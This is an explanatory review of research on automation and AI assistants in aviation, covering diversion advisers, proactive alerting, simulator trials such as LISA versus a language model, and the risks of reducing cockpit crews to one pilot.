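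People can also trust automation too little. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board (FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*). The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. The collision avoidance system then issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed the system and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended.

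The transcript in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official report by Germany's BFU, shows that the Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One said "It says 'climb'", and another answered "He is guiding us down". They did not tell the controller about the system's instruction. The Aviation Safety Network lists the immediate causes as the controller's late detection and the crew's continued descent against the system's advice. The BFU also found that the rules for using the system were incomplete and partly contradictory.

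Crews cannot work out which instructions take priority in the last minute before a collision. In FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol says the collision-avoidance system's advice takes precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. An AI assistant that can issue instructions would add another source, so its priority has to be set before it enters service.

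### Does more automation make failures worse?

"Degree of automation" (DOA) combines the level of automation with how far it extends through the four functions, from acquiring information to acting. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but makes failures worse, just as taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues cite their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments as support for this idea.

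The meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated how consistently the outcomes rose or fell with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to +1. As automation increased, routine performance tended to improve (+0.51), while performance after the automation broke down (−0.34, from nine experiments) and situation awareness (−0.29) tended to get worse. These figures measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much performance changed.

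The decline in performance after a breakdown was much more consistent (−0.90) when experiments compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected actions. That boundary roughly separates EASA's level 1A from 1B. However, the figure is weak evidence for a design rule, because only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown.

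Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students. One of the four tested en-route controllers and found no significant effect of the degree of automation on any measure. Another tested airline pilots but contributed only a measure of routine performance.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and failures caused no detectable extra harm. Wickens and colleagues replied that a plant valve had failed while the support system kept working. They also noted that each condition had only eight crews, and that the awareness test had crews identify which readings mattered, not report what the readings were. These serious objections leave open whether the effect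 holds for professionals in complex work.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a failure. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) uses three aviation events to argue against defining failure too narrowly. At Überlingen, for example, the collision avoidance system worked, and the problem was how people and rules interacted with it.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) tested 204 students in simulated air traffic control. Half used software that highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and half used software that resolved conflicts by itself. Both versions missed six of 30 conflicts. When that happened, students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to step in, a small to medium effect (0.46 standard deviations), but they caught about as many of the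 missed conflicts as the other group.

A delay of 12 seconds matters little if a controller has 160 seconds to respond, as in the level 3A example of the converging airliners, but a lot if a breach of separation is a minute away. The software failed about once every 15 minutes, so the students had good reason to stay alert. High workload was a greater danger than boredom. With each extra point of workload on a ten-point scale, relative to their own average, students became 1.75 times less likely to catch a conflict the software had missed.

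Less automation is not always safer. In another simulated control experiment with 192 participants, the software failed only once. Participants whose highlighting failed were 42 percentage points more likely to miss the conflict than those whose automatic resolver failed, probably because they had come to rely on the highlighting to tell them where to look. When only the resolver failed, participants who had both tools noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than those who had the resolver alone. An assistant at EASA's level 1A could therefore still leave a controller at serious risk of missing a conflict that it failed to highlight.

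### What AI changes

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) argues that the problems Bainbridge described all apply to AI, and adds five more. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, is the most dated because it was based on the systems of 2023. The other four concern the people who use AI, and become more serious as AI improves.

More capable and adaptive AI is harder to supervise partly because it is harder to understand. People predict a system's behaviour from a mental model of how it works, which is hard to form for a trained network. If the system keeps learning, even an accurate mental model goes out of date. Developers can prevent this by freezing the network before it enters service, but each new version could still behave differently.

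People also become worse at compensating for the AI's weaknesses. They can work safely with a flawed tool if they know when to pay more attention, but this requires noticing when their own awareness is low. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness correlated very poorly with objective measures. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% thought the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency.

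The AI's limits and biases are hidden, and its advice influences the person who is supposed to check it. People tend to start from the recommendation and look for evidence that supports it, so a controller who sees a proposed descent before examining the traffic is not giving an independent second opinion. Natural-sounding language also makes it harder to judge whether the AI is trustworthy, because a fluent answer can be wrong.

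*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, 2026) notes that researchers established the classic effects with trained operators in narrow domains, and leaves open whether they hold for generative AI used by the public. Most aviation assistants are still narrow tools for trained users, so the older research is more relevant to them than to general chatbots.

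### How many errors get through?

The rate of uncaught errors is the assistant's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the person misses, so it rises when the person becomes less vigilant. To illustrate with assumed rates, suppose an assistant makes one error in every 1,000 decisions. If the person catches 90% of the errors, one decision in 10,000 is an uncaught error. If complacency cuts the catch rate to 30%, the figure rises to seven in 10,000.

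| Assistant's error rate | Errors the person catches | Uncaught errors per 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30% | 0.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | None | 1 |

The last two rows show that better software can make up for worse supervision. If the assistant becomes ten times more reliable, the result is no worse than in the first row, even if the person stops catching errors altogether. If it becomes only twice as reliable, a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% cancels out the improvement.

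The model treats all errors as equally serious and equally easy to catch. In practice, the situations that the assistant handles badly may also confuse the person, and errors may cluster, such as during a storm that the training data did not cover. The person may also catch an error too late to correct it. Other defences, such as the collision avoidance system, may stop some of the errors that get through.

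The model also omits the controller's own mistakes. If a controller wrongly rejects 1% of the assistant's correct decisions, that adds about 100 interventions per 10,000 decisions, although many would be harmless. And the table has no row for a controller working without the assistant, so it can't show whether the assistant improves safety.

### The case for automation

Airline flying has become far safer over the same decades in which aircraft gained better autopilots, flight management systems, and warnings of terrain and other traffic. The improvement cannot all be credited to automation, because engines, radar, weather forecasting and training also improved. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reports that when screens and computers replaced dials in the cockpit, there was at first a spate of "automation-assisted accidents".

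There is still a strong case that automation has helped overall. Endsley cites a study that found 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. Airlines made hundreds of millions of flights over that period, and the count excludes accidents that automation prevented. Removing the autopilot from long-haul aircraft would keep pilots in practice, but tired pilots would have to hold altitude by hand for hours. However, this safety record comes almost entirely from systems whose rules engineers wrote and could inspect, so developers cannot assume it applies to an assistant that learned its behaviour from data.

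## How well do assistants advise pilots in flight?

Many cockpit assistants only inform pilots or propose options, leaving every decision to the pilots. Such an assistant is worth having if it helps pilots decide better, or equally well in less time. Several research groups have studied this for diversions, in which a flight lands at an airport other than its planned destination.

### Choosing another airport

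Pilots learn to make this kind of decision in a set order. A common scheme is FORDEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. For a diversion, the facts include fuel, weather, runway lengths and notices about closed runways or broken equipment, and crews have to collect them from several sources.

HAIKU's rerouting assistant, COMBI, proposes up to three airports based on the remaining fuel, the weather, whether the runway suits the aircraft, whether the airline has a maintenance or ground-handling contract there, and how easily passengers could travel on. Its developers trained it on labelled examples. The crew can query its proposals, or ignore them and find their own solution.

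*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* compares COMBI's calculation time of under a minute with the 12 to 15 minutes a crew can take to find a suitable airport. This comparison overstates the time saved, because the crew still has to read COMBI's proposals, question them and agree on one.

COMBI's designers also wanted pilots to be able to state a goal without adjusting every parameter. *Human-AI Teaming for Cockpit Assistance* (dos Reis, Villani et al., 2024) describes these goals, called "operational intentions", as high-level abstractions that the crew and the assistant share. In a mock-up, pilots ranked three of them on a triangle: passenger comfort, airline profitability and "pilot cognitive comfort" (sparing the crew mental effort). Pilots could not trade safety for any of these, and COMBI proposed only routes that met its fuel and landing performance requirements.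 It showed safety as a grey bar fixed at 100%, but the bar can only reflect dangers that COMBI has data on, so a crew should not read it as a guarantee.

*Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, 2024) describes COMBI's first validation, in which six airline pilots used the mock-up on a flight from Marseille to Munich, in weather typical of each season. Each pilot tried three versions, based on EASA's levels 1B, 2A and 2B. At 1B, COMBI offered three routes, all favouring the pilot's top intention. At 2A, it offered a single route if the threat was minor and otherwise three, as at 1B. At 2B, it offered two routes that balanced the top intention against the pilot's other two intentions.

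The pilots rated level 1B the most useful and 2A the least, although the researchers had expected each level to improve on the one below. All three levels scored above 5 out of 10. Pilots decided quickly with 2A, but Hentati and colleagues suspect that some accepted the single route just because it was offered. The trial did not measure the quality of the decisions, and no pilot did the task unaided, so it cannot show that COMBI improves decisions. The researchers planned to test a new version in a simulator.

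The German Aerospace Centre (DLR) tried a simpler tool in a more realistic setting. González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *DLR Project NICo*, put seven two-pilot crews in a full-motion Airbus A320 simulator and jammed the flaps shortly after take-off, which made the aircraft burn more fuel and need a longer runway. A tablet application ranked airports by distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and the runway left after stopping. The pilots liked the application and thought it important that they could follow how the ranking worked. Their workload averaged only 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, but this may be because the scenario was undemanding, since the fault was not urgent and every crew had the application.

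Pilots could also change how much each criterion counted, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose airport A scores 9 out of 10 for fuel and 4 for passenger connections, while airport B scores 6 and 8. With equal weights, B wins by an average of 7 to 6.5. If fuel counts double, A wins by 7.3 to 6.7. However, changing the weights cannot account for a factor that the software leaves out.

### Faster or better?

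Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, built that weakness into an experiment with 32 professional pilots, nearly all first officers, in a desktop A320 simulator. Each pilot used one of four versions of a diversion tool, with eight pilots per version. The plain version was a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and flying times. Another version ranked the airports and recommended up to three of them once an emergency began. A "continuous" version highlighted possible problems in yellow and red throughout the flight but made no recommendations. The fourth version combined the highlights in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

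In one scenario, an engine failed on a flight from Geneva to London. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, which the software also recommended. Pilots with AI support decided sooner but no better, since nearly everyone without it made the same choice. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, the nearest airport. Pilots with the plain table were about as fast as those with only recommendations or only highlights, because the nearest airport was quick to check.

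In the last scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, but did not account for the other flights that would divert there. In the real event on which the scenario was based, Hanover ran out of room. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version of the tool | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with the plain table | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
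|---|---|---|
| Plain table | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 85 seconds | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous highlights | 99 seconds | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 119 seconds | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations therefore saved time when the choice was fairly clear, but misled pilots when the software lacked an important fact. They did not even save time in the Hamburg scenario, where nobody was in a hurry. The researchers had warned the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, but pilots were still misled.

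These figures are rough because each group had only eight pilots. Only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant, and the 85-second saving narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold. Still, the pilots' reasoning supports the same interpretation. Only two pilots in the recommendations group thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. Zhang and colleagues call this forward reasoning, from the situation to a choice. A pilot who starts from a recommendation and looks for objections reasons backward, and may check only the factors on the screen.

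Highlights can mislead too. The software marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a good choice of airport. Many pilots considered the wet runways harmless but found the red hard to ignore.

Thirty of the 32 pilots valued the quick overview of information most, and the plain table provided that without AI. A trial of COMBI should therefore compare it with a well-designed table as well as with current practice. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the benefit of gathering the facts in one place for a benefit of the AI.

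DLR is also developing Hawkeye, an assistant that continuously displays the three best alternate airports. DLR says it weighs up to 15 factors for each airport, including logistical and political ones. Considering more factors should make omissions like the traffic at Hanover less common, but it also makes the ranking harder for a pilot to follow.

### Warning before the pilot asks

A diversion tool helps pilots who already know that something is wrong. In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested an assistant for pilots who may not have noticed a problem yet. The researchers, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs, randomly assigned 23 volunteer pilots to one of two assistants.

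The researchers' own assistant, LISA, receives live flight data and uses rules and machine learning to compare the aircraft's state with reports of past accidents and near-accidents. It gives short spoken and written alerts without waiting for a question. The comparison group had Claude 3 Opus, a large language model made by Anthropic, which answered spoken or typed questions and could look up aircraft manuals, instructional videos and airport information. The pilots knew they were evaluating one of two AI systems, but not which one.

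Each pilot worked alone in a desktop simulator. They had to fly a fully loaded Beech G36 (a small single-engine propeller aircraft) out of Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado. The simulated temperature was 39°C, which made the air as thin as it would normally be at about 14,000 feet and left the aircraft barely able to climb. Pilots had unlimited time to plan.

In the first scenario, the engine was not producing full power. The only sign was that it reached 2,500 revolutions per minute during take-off instead of at least 2,650. Pilots passed only if they abandoned the take-off. None of the pilots using the language model did so, and all of them lost control and crashed. Of the pilots using LISA, 80% stopped in time.

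The researchers then told the pilots about the engine fault and gave them an aircraft without it. This time the risk was choosing the wrong runway direction or flap setting. The wind favoured taking off to the east, but that runway slopes uphill towards a canyon with no exit, so the opposite direction was safer. The take-off setting in the aircraft's 419-page handbook was flaps up, whereas most training aircraft take off better with the flaps slightly extended. Pilots had two attempts to reach 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. Four of the 11 pilots with the language model succeeded (36%), compared with all the pilots with LISA.

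Only two of the 11 pilots consulted the language model in the second scenario. It wrongly applied the usual advice for training aircraft to the G36, and both pilots crashed. Arnold and colleagues describe this as the first report of a language model's fabrication contributing to fatal crashes in a simulator. The other nine pilots had stopped using the model, which the researchers attribute to frustration and lost trust. Five of those nine also crashed, so most of the crashes happened without the model's advice.

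The difference between the groups is large, but it has several possible causes. LISA received the engine speed directly, while the language model had a description of the aircraft and the route, its reference documents and whatever the pilot told it. A pilot who had not noticed the low engine speed had no reason to ask about it, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of speaking first from the benefit of having live data. It also had no group without an assistant, so it does not show whether the language model made pilots less safe than they would have been alone.

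The researchers were also testing their own system, and they used scenarios that mirrored real accidents, which suit a tool that works from accident reports. They left out pilots who refused to fly in such conditions, although refusing was a safe decision. The results may not apply to airliners, where a second pilot monitors the take-off.

### Do newer models do better?

Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and far more capable models have replaced it. A current model might well give the right flap setting, but the underlying mistake has not disappeared. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested language-model agents on emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit and checked their actions against each aircraft's handbook. The agents deviated from aircraft-specific requirements because they relied on general knowledge, and they omitted steps in some repeated runs. Developers therefore need to run each test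 many times, since an assistant that gets a procedure right once may get it wrong the next time. The benchmark assesses the agents' own actions, so a trial with pilots would be needed to measure how often a person catches the errors.

Larger trials with pilots have begun. DLR tested AIR-DA, the JARVIS project's cockpit assistant, with 21 commercial pilots in September and October 2025. Each pilot went through three situations, covering departure, cruise and preparation for landing, once with the assistant and once without. Researchers tracked the pilots' eye movements and recorded their decisions. The team was still analysing the data when CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* described the trial.

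FlightGlobal reports on another comparison, by Stanford University researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Twenty-four student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 business jet with and without an AI copilot, and the researchers used a simulator for chains of failures too dangerous to attempt in the air. The results were pending when the report was published. Unlike the MIT experiment, both trials include flights without the assistant, so they could show whether having one is better than having none.

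### Unstable approaches

An approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path, at the right speed and ready to land by a specified height. If it isn't, airline procedures typically require a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. But *Real-Time Go-Around Prediction* (2024), a study of New York's JFK airport, cites an estimate that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in a go-around.

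The study uses historical data to predict the probability of a go-around during an approach, to alert pilots and controllers when it is high. An alert could help a controller prepare for an aircraft that may suddenly need airspace again. The prediction is less suitable as advice to pilots, because a model trained on past flights learns what crews did, not what they should have done. If 970 of 1,000 unstable approaches in the data ended in a landing, an accurate model will usually give an unstable approach a low probability of a go-around. A pilot could mistake that low probability for a sign that continuing is safe.

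An assistant would help pilots more by comparing the approach with the airline's own limits. Fixed rules can check the current speed and path, while a trained model might predict whether the aircraft will be stable by the required height. An earlier warning would give the crew time to correct the approach instead of abandoning it.

Two European projects have built cockpit assistants to help pilots decide whether to continue an approach or go around. According to CORDIS, HARVIS developed one to support a pilot flying alone and also applied the concept to emergency diversions. Beller, Bjurling and colleagues (2025) describe simulator exercises with airline pilots at the Technical University of Munich for SafeTEAM's Stabilized Approach Digital Assistant. Trials of this kind should count the unstable approaches that crews continue, not just collect pilots' opinions of the assistant. They should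 also count the safe approaches that crews abandon, because a go-around has its own costs and risks.

### Radio messages

Pilots receive many of their instructions by radio and have to remember them while flying. They repeat each important instruction to the controller, a practice called readback, so that the controller can catch mistakes. In *ATCion*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a display of the same name that shows instructions as icons with a few key words. They worked with 22 pilots and one controller, and designed 30 icons for the most important terms in radio messages.

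Twelve participants then flew approaches and landings in virtual reality, receiving instructions by voice alone, voice with text, and voice with icons. The icons made readbacks more accurate and reduced memory load, particularly for longer messages, without making the flying worse. Most participants preferred icons to text. ATCion is meant mainly for small aircraft with one pilot. Some aircraft can already receive text messages from controllers through a data link, but only for non-urgent instructions en route.

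A pilot can read back an instruction accurately and still not follow it. One pilot the researchers interviewed explained that someone can correctly read back "hold short", an order to stop before a runway, and then cross the runway out of habit. An icon that stays in view might prevent this, but finding out would require a trial that counts wrong actions as well as wrong readbacks.

ATCion is a way of presenting messages, and a working assistant would also need to obtain them. AIR-DA monitors radio conversations during taxi and take-off to help with clearances. If such software gets an altitude wrong, the display will show the error as clearly as it would show the correct altitude. The pilot therefore still has to listen to the radio and read instructions back to the controller.

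### Who should speak first?

If a danger is developing and the pilot may not have noticed, the assistant has to warn them without being asked. It will also raise false alarms, which the MIT experiment could not measure because both of its scenarios were dangerous. Nearly all real flights are safe. Suppose one flight in 1,000 faces a danger the assistant can recognise, and it gives an alert on 90% of those flights but also on 1% of safe ones. Over 10,000 flights, it would give nine justified alerts and about 100 false ones. Pilots who find that 11 out of 12 alerts are wrong will soon start to ignore them, so a proactive assistant needs long trials on ordinary flights before anyone can judge its value.

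Alerts also have to be short. In the MIT experiment, many users complained that the language model was verbose. LISA's messages during take-off covered one thing at a time, such as the best speed for the climb or a reminder to raise the landing gear. A pilot close to the ground has no time to read a paragraph or compose a question. On-demand answers suit planning better, when the pilot knows what to ask and can check the reply against the handbook.

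Assistants help most with diversions when they support pilots before anything goes wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, some pilots who had highlights during normal flight prepared a plan for an urgent landing. When the passenger fell ill, several of them used the recommendation only to confirm their plan. Pilots who had both highlights and recommendations decided 82 seconds sooner on average than those who had only recommendations, although this difference also narrowly missed the 5% significance threshold.

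An assistant could therefore display the facts throughout the flight but withhold its recommended airport until the crew has named a choice. This would encourage forward reasoning but slow the decision somewhat. A crew with an hour of flying left has time for this, but a crew with a dying passenger may not, so pilots should also be able to get the recommendation immediately on request.

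## Could an AI assistant replace the second pilot?

Diversion tools such as COMBI assist a crew of two pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have also approached EASA about flying large airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are on board, but one flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This mainly concerns long-haul flights, on which airlines now carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. In single-pilot operations (SiPO), only one pilot is on board from take-off to landing.

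European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. The two pilots do not both have to be awake all the time. Under "controlled rest", one can nap for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control. On extended minimum-crew flights, the rest period could last up to two and a half hours, and airlines would plan it in advance.

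EASA commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that a level of safety equivalent to today's "can currently not be demonstrated" for extended minimum-crew flights. This conclusion reflects missing evidence as well as danger, because the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned. Neither of the study's two simulator trials included an AI assistant, but the trials showed what the second pilot contributes, and so what an assistant would have to supply: cross-checking, a share of the workload, cover for incapacitation, and help after a shock.

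### Cross-checking

In September 2024, nine two-pilot crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe two flights on which the captain in command left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone. A passenger fell ill and eventually had a heart attack on one flight, and two hydraulic systems failed on the other.

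In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion without waiting for the captain to return to duty. Four of those crews changed the airport once the captain was back. One pilot had picked Lisbon without noticing that strong crosswinds had closed it, but a captain on another crew made the same mistake. No crew flew either scenario with both pilots present from the start, so the trial cannot show how many of these mistakes a normal crew would have made.

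Several pilots asked for a system that would propose alternate airports, which is what COMBI does. But somebody still has to check the software's suggestions, and in Zhang's experiment most pilots who received only recommendations overlooked the traffic at Hanover. To replace the second pilot's checking, an assistant would have to start from the pilot's own choice and test it, for example by checking whether the airport is open and whether the aircraft can stop on that runway with its failed systems. The Lisbon error would be easy to catch this way, because the closure had been published.

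Software could also check some routine actions, such as whether the heading a pilot dials in matches the controller's instruction. A second pilot can check this by listening to the radio and looking at the dial. An assistant that monitors radio messages, as AIR-DA does, could in principle compare the instruction with the selected heading.

Judgements, such as whether a passenger is ill enough to justify a diversion, are harder to check. Rutten and colleagues expect software to cross-check some predictable tasks but not all. The pilot would have to check their own work on the rest, and the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also keep them from noticing it.

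Actions that the pilot cannot undo need special care. A pilot alone with an engine fire could wait for the colleague to wake up, ask the software to confirm the shutdown, or let the software shut the engine down. Asking for confirmation would reverse management by consent, since the pilot would act only after the software approved. Designers would then need to let the pilot overrule a wrong refusal.

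### Sharing the workload

On the flight with the sick passenger, the pilots flying alone gave their mental demand a median rating of 3 out of 10, with individual ratings from 1 to 8.5. After the double hydraulic failure, two pilots rated it 10 and another 8.1, although the autopilot still worked. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another alarm. He attributed the mistake to his workload. Pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in a less automated aircraft, such as the A320.

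A struggling pilot can wake the other one, but the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The A350 trial therefore barred the returning captain from acting or taking part in decisions for 15 minutes, during which an airliner at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles. Captains broke the rule in five of the nine illness flights and six of the nine hydraulic failures, although they had been awake in a briefing room or coffee bar rather than asleep. One pilot who did wait for the captain kept flying towards Iceland with the hydraulics failing, passing up alternatives in the British Isles.

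*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia" and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the study's other trial, which put five crews in an A320 simulator in the early morning and let pilots sleep. For three crews, an airport closure ended the rest after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the rest period and faced the fire 40 minutes after it ended. Both groups dealt with the fire at about the same speed, but one of the three woken pilots felt unfit to act, and the captain had to do everything. With only five crews, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The researchers had planned to test ten crews, each in both conditions, but struggled to recruit pilots.

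The pilot who stays awake also gets tired. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue during the rest period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

An assistant could help with the handover. In the A350 trial, the aircraft's status pages showed returning captains which systems had failed, but some captains missed having a history of what their colleague had done. One suggested a summary on the display. Software could keep a log of those actions throughout the rest period, so the pilot flying would not have to reconstruct them during an emergency.

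An AI assistant could also prompt the pilot to ask for help sooner. Four of the nine pilots called the captain back early in the passenger's illness and tended to have less work to do alone, while the other five waited until the passenger had a heart attack. Pilots warned that in real life they would hesitate to wake a captain without a good reason, especially if the airline had planned the crew's hours around the captain's rest, because ending it early could force the flight to divert. An agreed threshold, announced by the software, might make that decision easier, but the captain would still take just as long to become alert after waking.

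Toilet breaks are also a problem when one pilot flies while the other rests. Healthy pilots average a little over two hours between toilet visits, but a rest period could last two and a half hours. If the pilot flying has to leave while the other is still groggy, no fully fit pilot is at the controls.

### Covering for an incapacitated pilot

The strongest historical evidence for a second pilot comes from accident data for 1980 to 1989, which Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) cite in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*. On charter and other on-demand flights in the United States, 32 cases of pilot incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. In 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely every time. These figures show that a second pilot is safer than no backup, but not how a second pilot compares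 with modern automation.

Partial incapacitation is harder to recognise than a collapse. In a survey for the EASA study, 4,161 pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours on average. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, so the rate is only a rough guide.

A human colleague is not especially quick to notice. In a 1971 simulation, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect subtle incapacitation, with an average of 90 seconds. But a colleague can draw on many signs, including sweating, a change in skin colour or an odd control input, and can ask the pilot what is wrong. The available substitutes each cover less:

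| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Eye-tracking camera | Can detect drowsiness, but lighting and sunglasses may make it unreliable |
| Software that looks for illogical inputs | Has little to go on in cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods |
| A button the pilot must press regularly | May interrupt other tasks or raise false alarms |
| Visits by cabin crew every 15 minutes | Could miss a collapse for almost 15 minutes; many cargo flights have no cabin crew |

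If a lone pilot falls asleep in cruise, the autopilot can usually keep the aircraft safe for a few minutes until someone notices. But after a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people can typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask. The aircraft would need to start an emergency descent by itself.

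Single-pilot operations demand much more of the system. Close to the ground, it would have to detect incapacitation almost instantly. There would be no other pilot to wake, so the aircraft itself would have to abandon or complete the take-off, choose an airport, fly there and land. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would need to be able to fly autonomously. The pilot would then mainly monitor the automation and step in for unforeseen events, a role Bainbridge found people poorly suited to.

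### Automatic emergency landing

Some small aircraft already have part of this capability. An automatic landing system, such as Garmin's Autoland, can land the aircraft if the pilot collapses. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can engage on its own when it detects that the pilot is unable to fly. Other systems automatically lower the aircraft's altitude after a loss of cabin pressure, or help the pilot of a single-engine aircraft reach an airport after the engine fails.

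An automatic landing system has full authority, but only in one specific kind of emergency. It doesn't coordinate with the pilot or divide tasks during normal flight, so it is much simpler to specify than a virtual co-pilot. The difficult part is deciding when it should take over. A person can make that decision by pressing the button, but Rutten and colleagues could not establish how existing systems that activate automatically determine that a pilot is incapacitated.

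A healthy pilot needs a way to take back control if the system activates by mistake, but a confused pilot might use it when the system's help is needed. A lack of oxygen, for example, can impair judgement before it causes unconsciousness. The system could require the pilot to complete a short task before it gives back control, although this would delay a healthy pilot who needed control at once.

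Airliners have higher safety standards than small aircraft, so success in small aircraft would not show that an automatic landing system could replace an airliner's second pilot. Such a system also does only part of the second pilot's job. It could land the aircraft if the pilot had a heart attack, but it would not warn a healthy pilot that the chosen airport was closed. Airliners with two pilots could still carry the system in case both became incapacitated.

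### Help after a shock

Startle is a reflex, while surprise is a reaction to something that doesn't fit what the person expected. A lightning strike can cause both, but an unexpected change of autopilot mode may cause only surprise. Startle can disrupt manual tracking for up to ten seconds and some mental tasks for about half a minute, according to earlier laboratory work reviewed in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025).

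In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) studied 26 professional pilots flying alone in a moving simulator. Each flew eight scenarios, including a lightning strike, shifting cargo and a main display that went black. While flying, the pilots heard a series of numbers and clicked once for odd and twice for even. The more startled they said they were, the more slowly they responded. Surprise was not significantly linked to response speed. But the test covered only the first 28 seconds after each event, so it could have missed the effects of a longer-lasting misunderstanding.

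When one pilot is startled, the other can keep reading the instruments while the first recovers. This protection is imperfect because the same event may startle both. Air France 447 had two pilots at the controls when its autopilot disconnected.

HAIKU's assistant for startle, FOCUS, is meant for a pilot flying alone. *FOCUS*, by Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, describes two kinds of support. To calm the pilot, a green light brightens and dims in a ten-second cycle to pace the pilot's breathing, and a wrist device vibrates 60 times a minute, like a slow pulse. To restore situation awareness, an eye tracker records which instruments the pilot looks at. The assistant scores each reading based on how long the pilot has ignored it, how important it is and how fast it is changing. When the score drops too low, a coloured box appears around the reading, and should disappear when the pilot glances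 at it.

Five pilots, each flying alone, tried the FOCUS prototype in an A320 simulator. All five experienced a lightning strike that disconnected the automation on final approach, and three also had cargo shift just after take-off. FOCUS could not yet detect startle, so a researcher did this instead.

The pilots found the instrument highlighting more useful than the breathing guidance. One missed a change in speed until a box appeared around the speed reading. The pilots had little attention for their breathing while dealing with the failed automation, and none of them noticed the wrist pulse during the exercise. The eye tracker sometimes failed to register a glance, which left red boxes around instruments the pilot had already read. When several boxes appeared at once, pilots were unsure where to look first.

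The pilots also doubted that FOCUS reduced the harmful effects of startle. The trial had five participants and no flights without the assistant for comparison, so its results could guide the design but could not show whether the pilots were right. The wrist pulse, for instance, might have worked without anyone noticing.

Sharma and colleagues worked on the missing detector, using recordings from 34 people with no flying experience. They played a computer game that mimics cockpit tasks while sensors measured their heart activity, blood flow, breathing and skin conductance. A loud noise startled half of the participants, and a sudden reversal of the display's colours surprised the other half. The best models told startle from surprise with 85.7% accuracy and startle from a calm state with 88.8%. When they had to separate all three states, accuracy fell to 74.9%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

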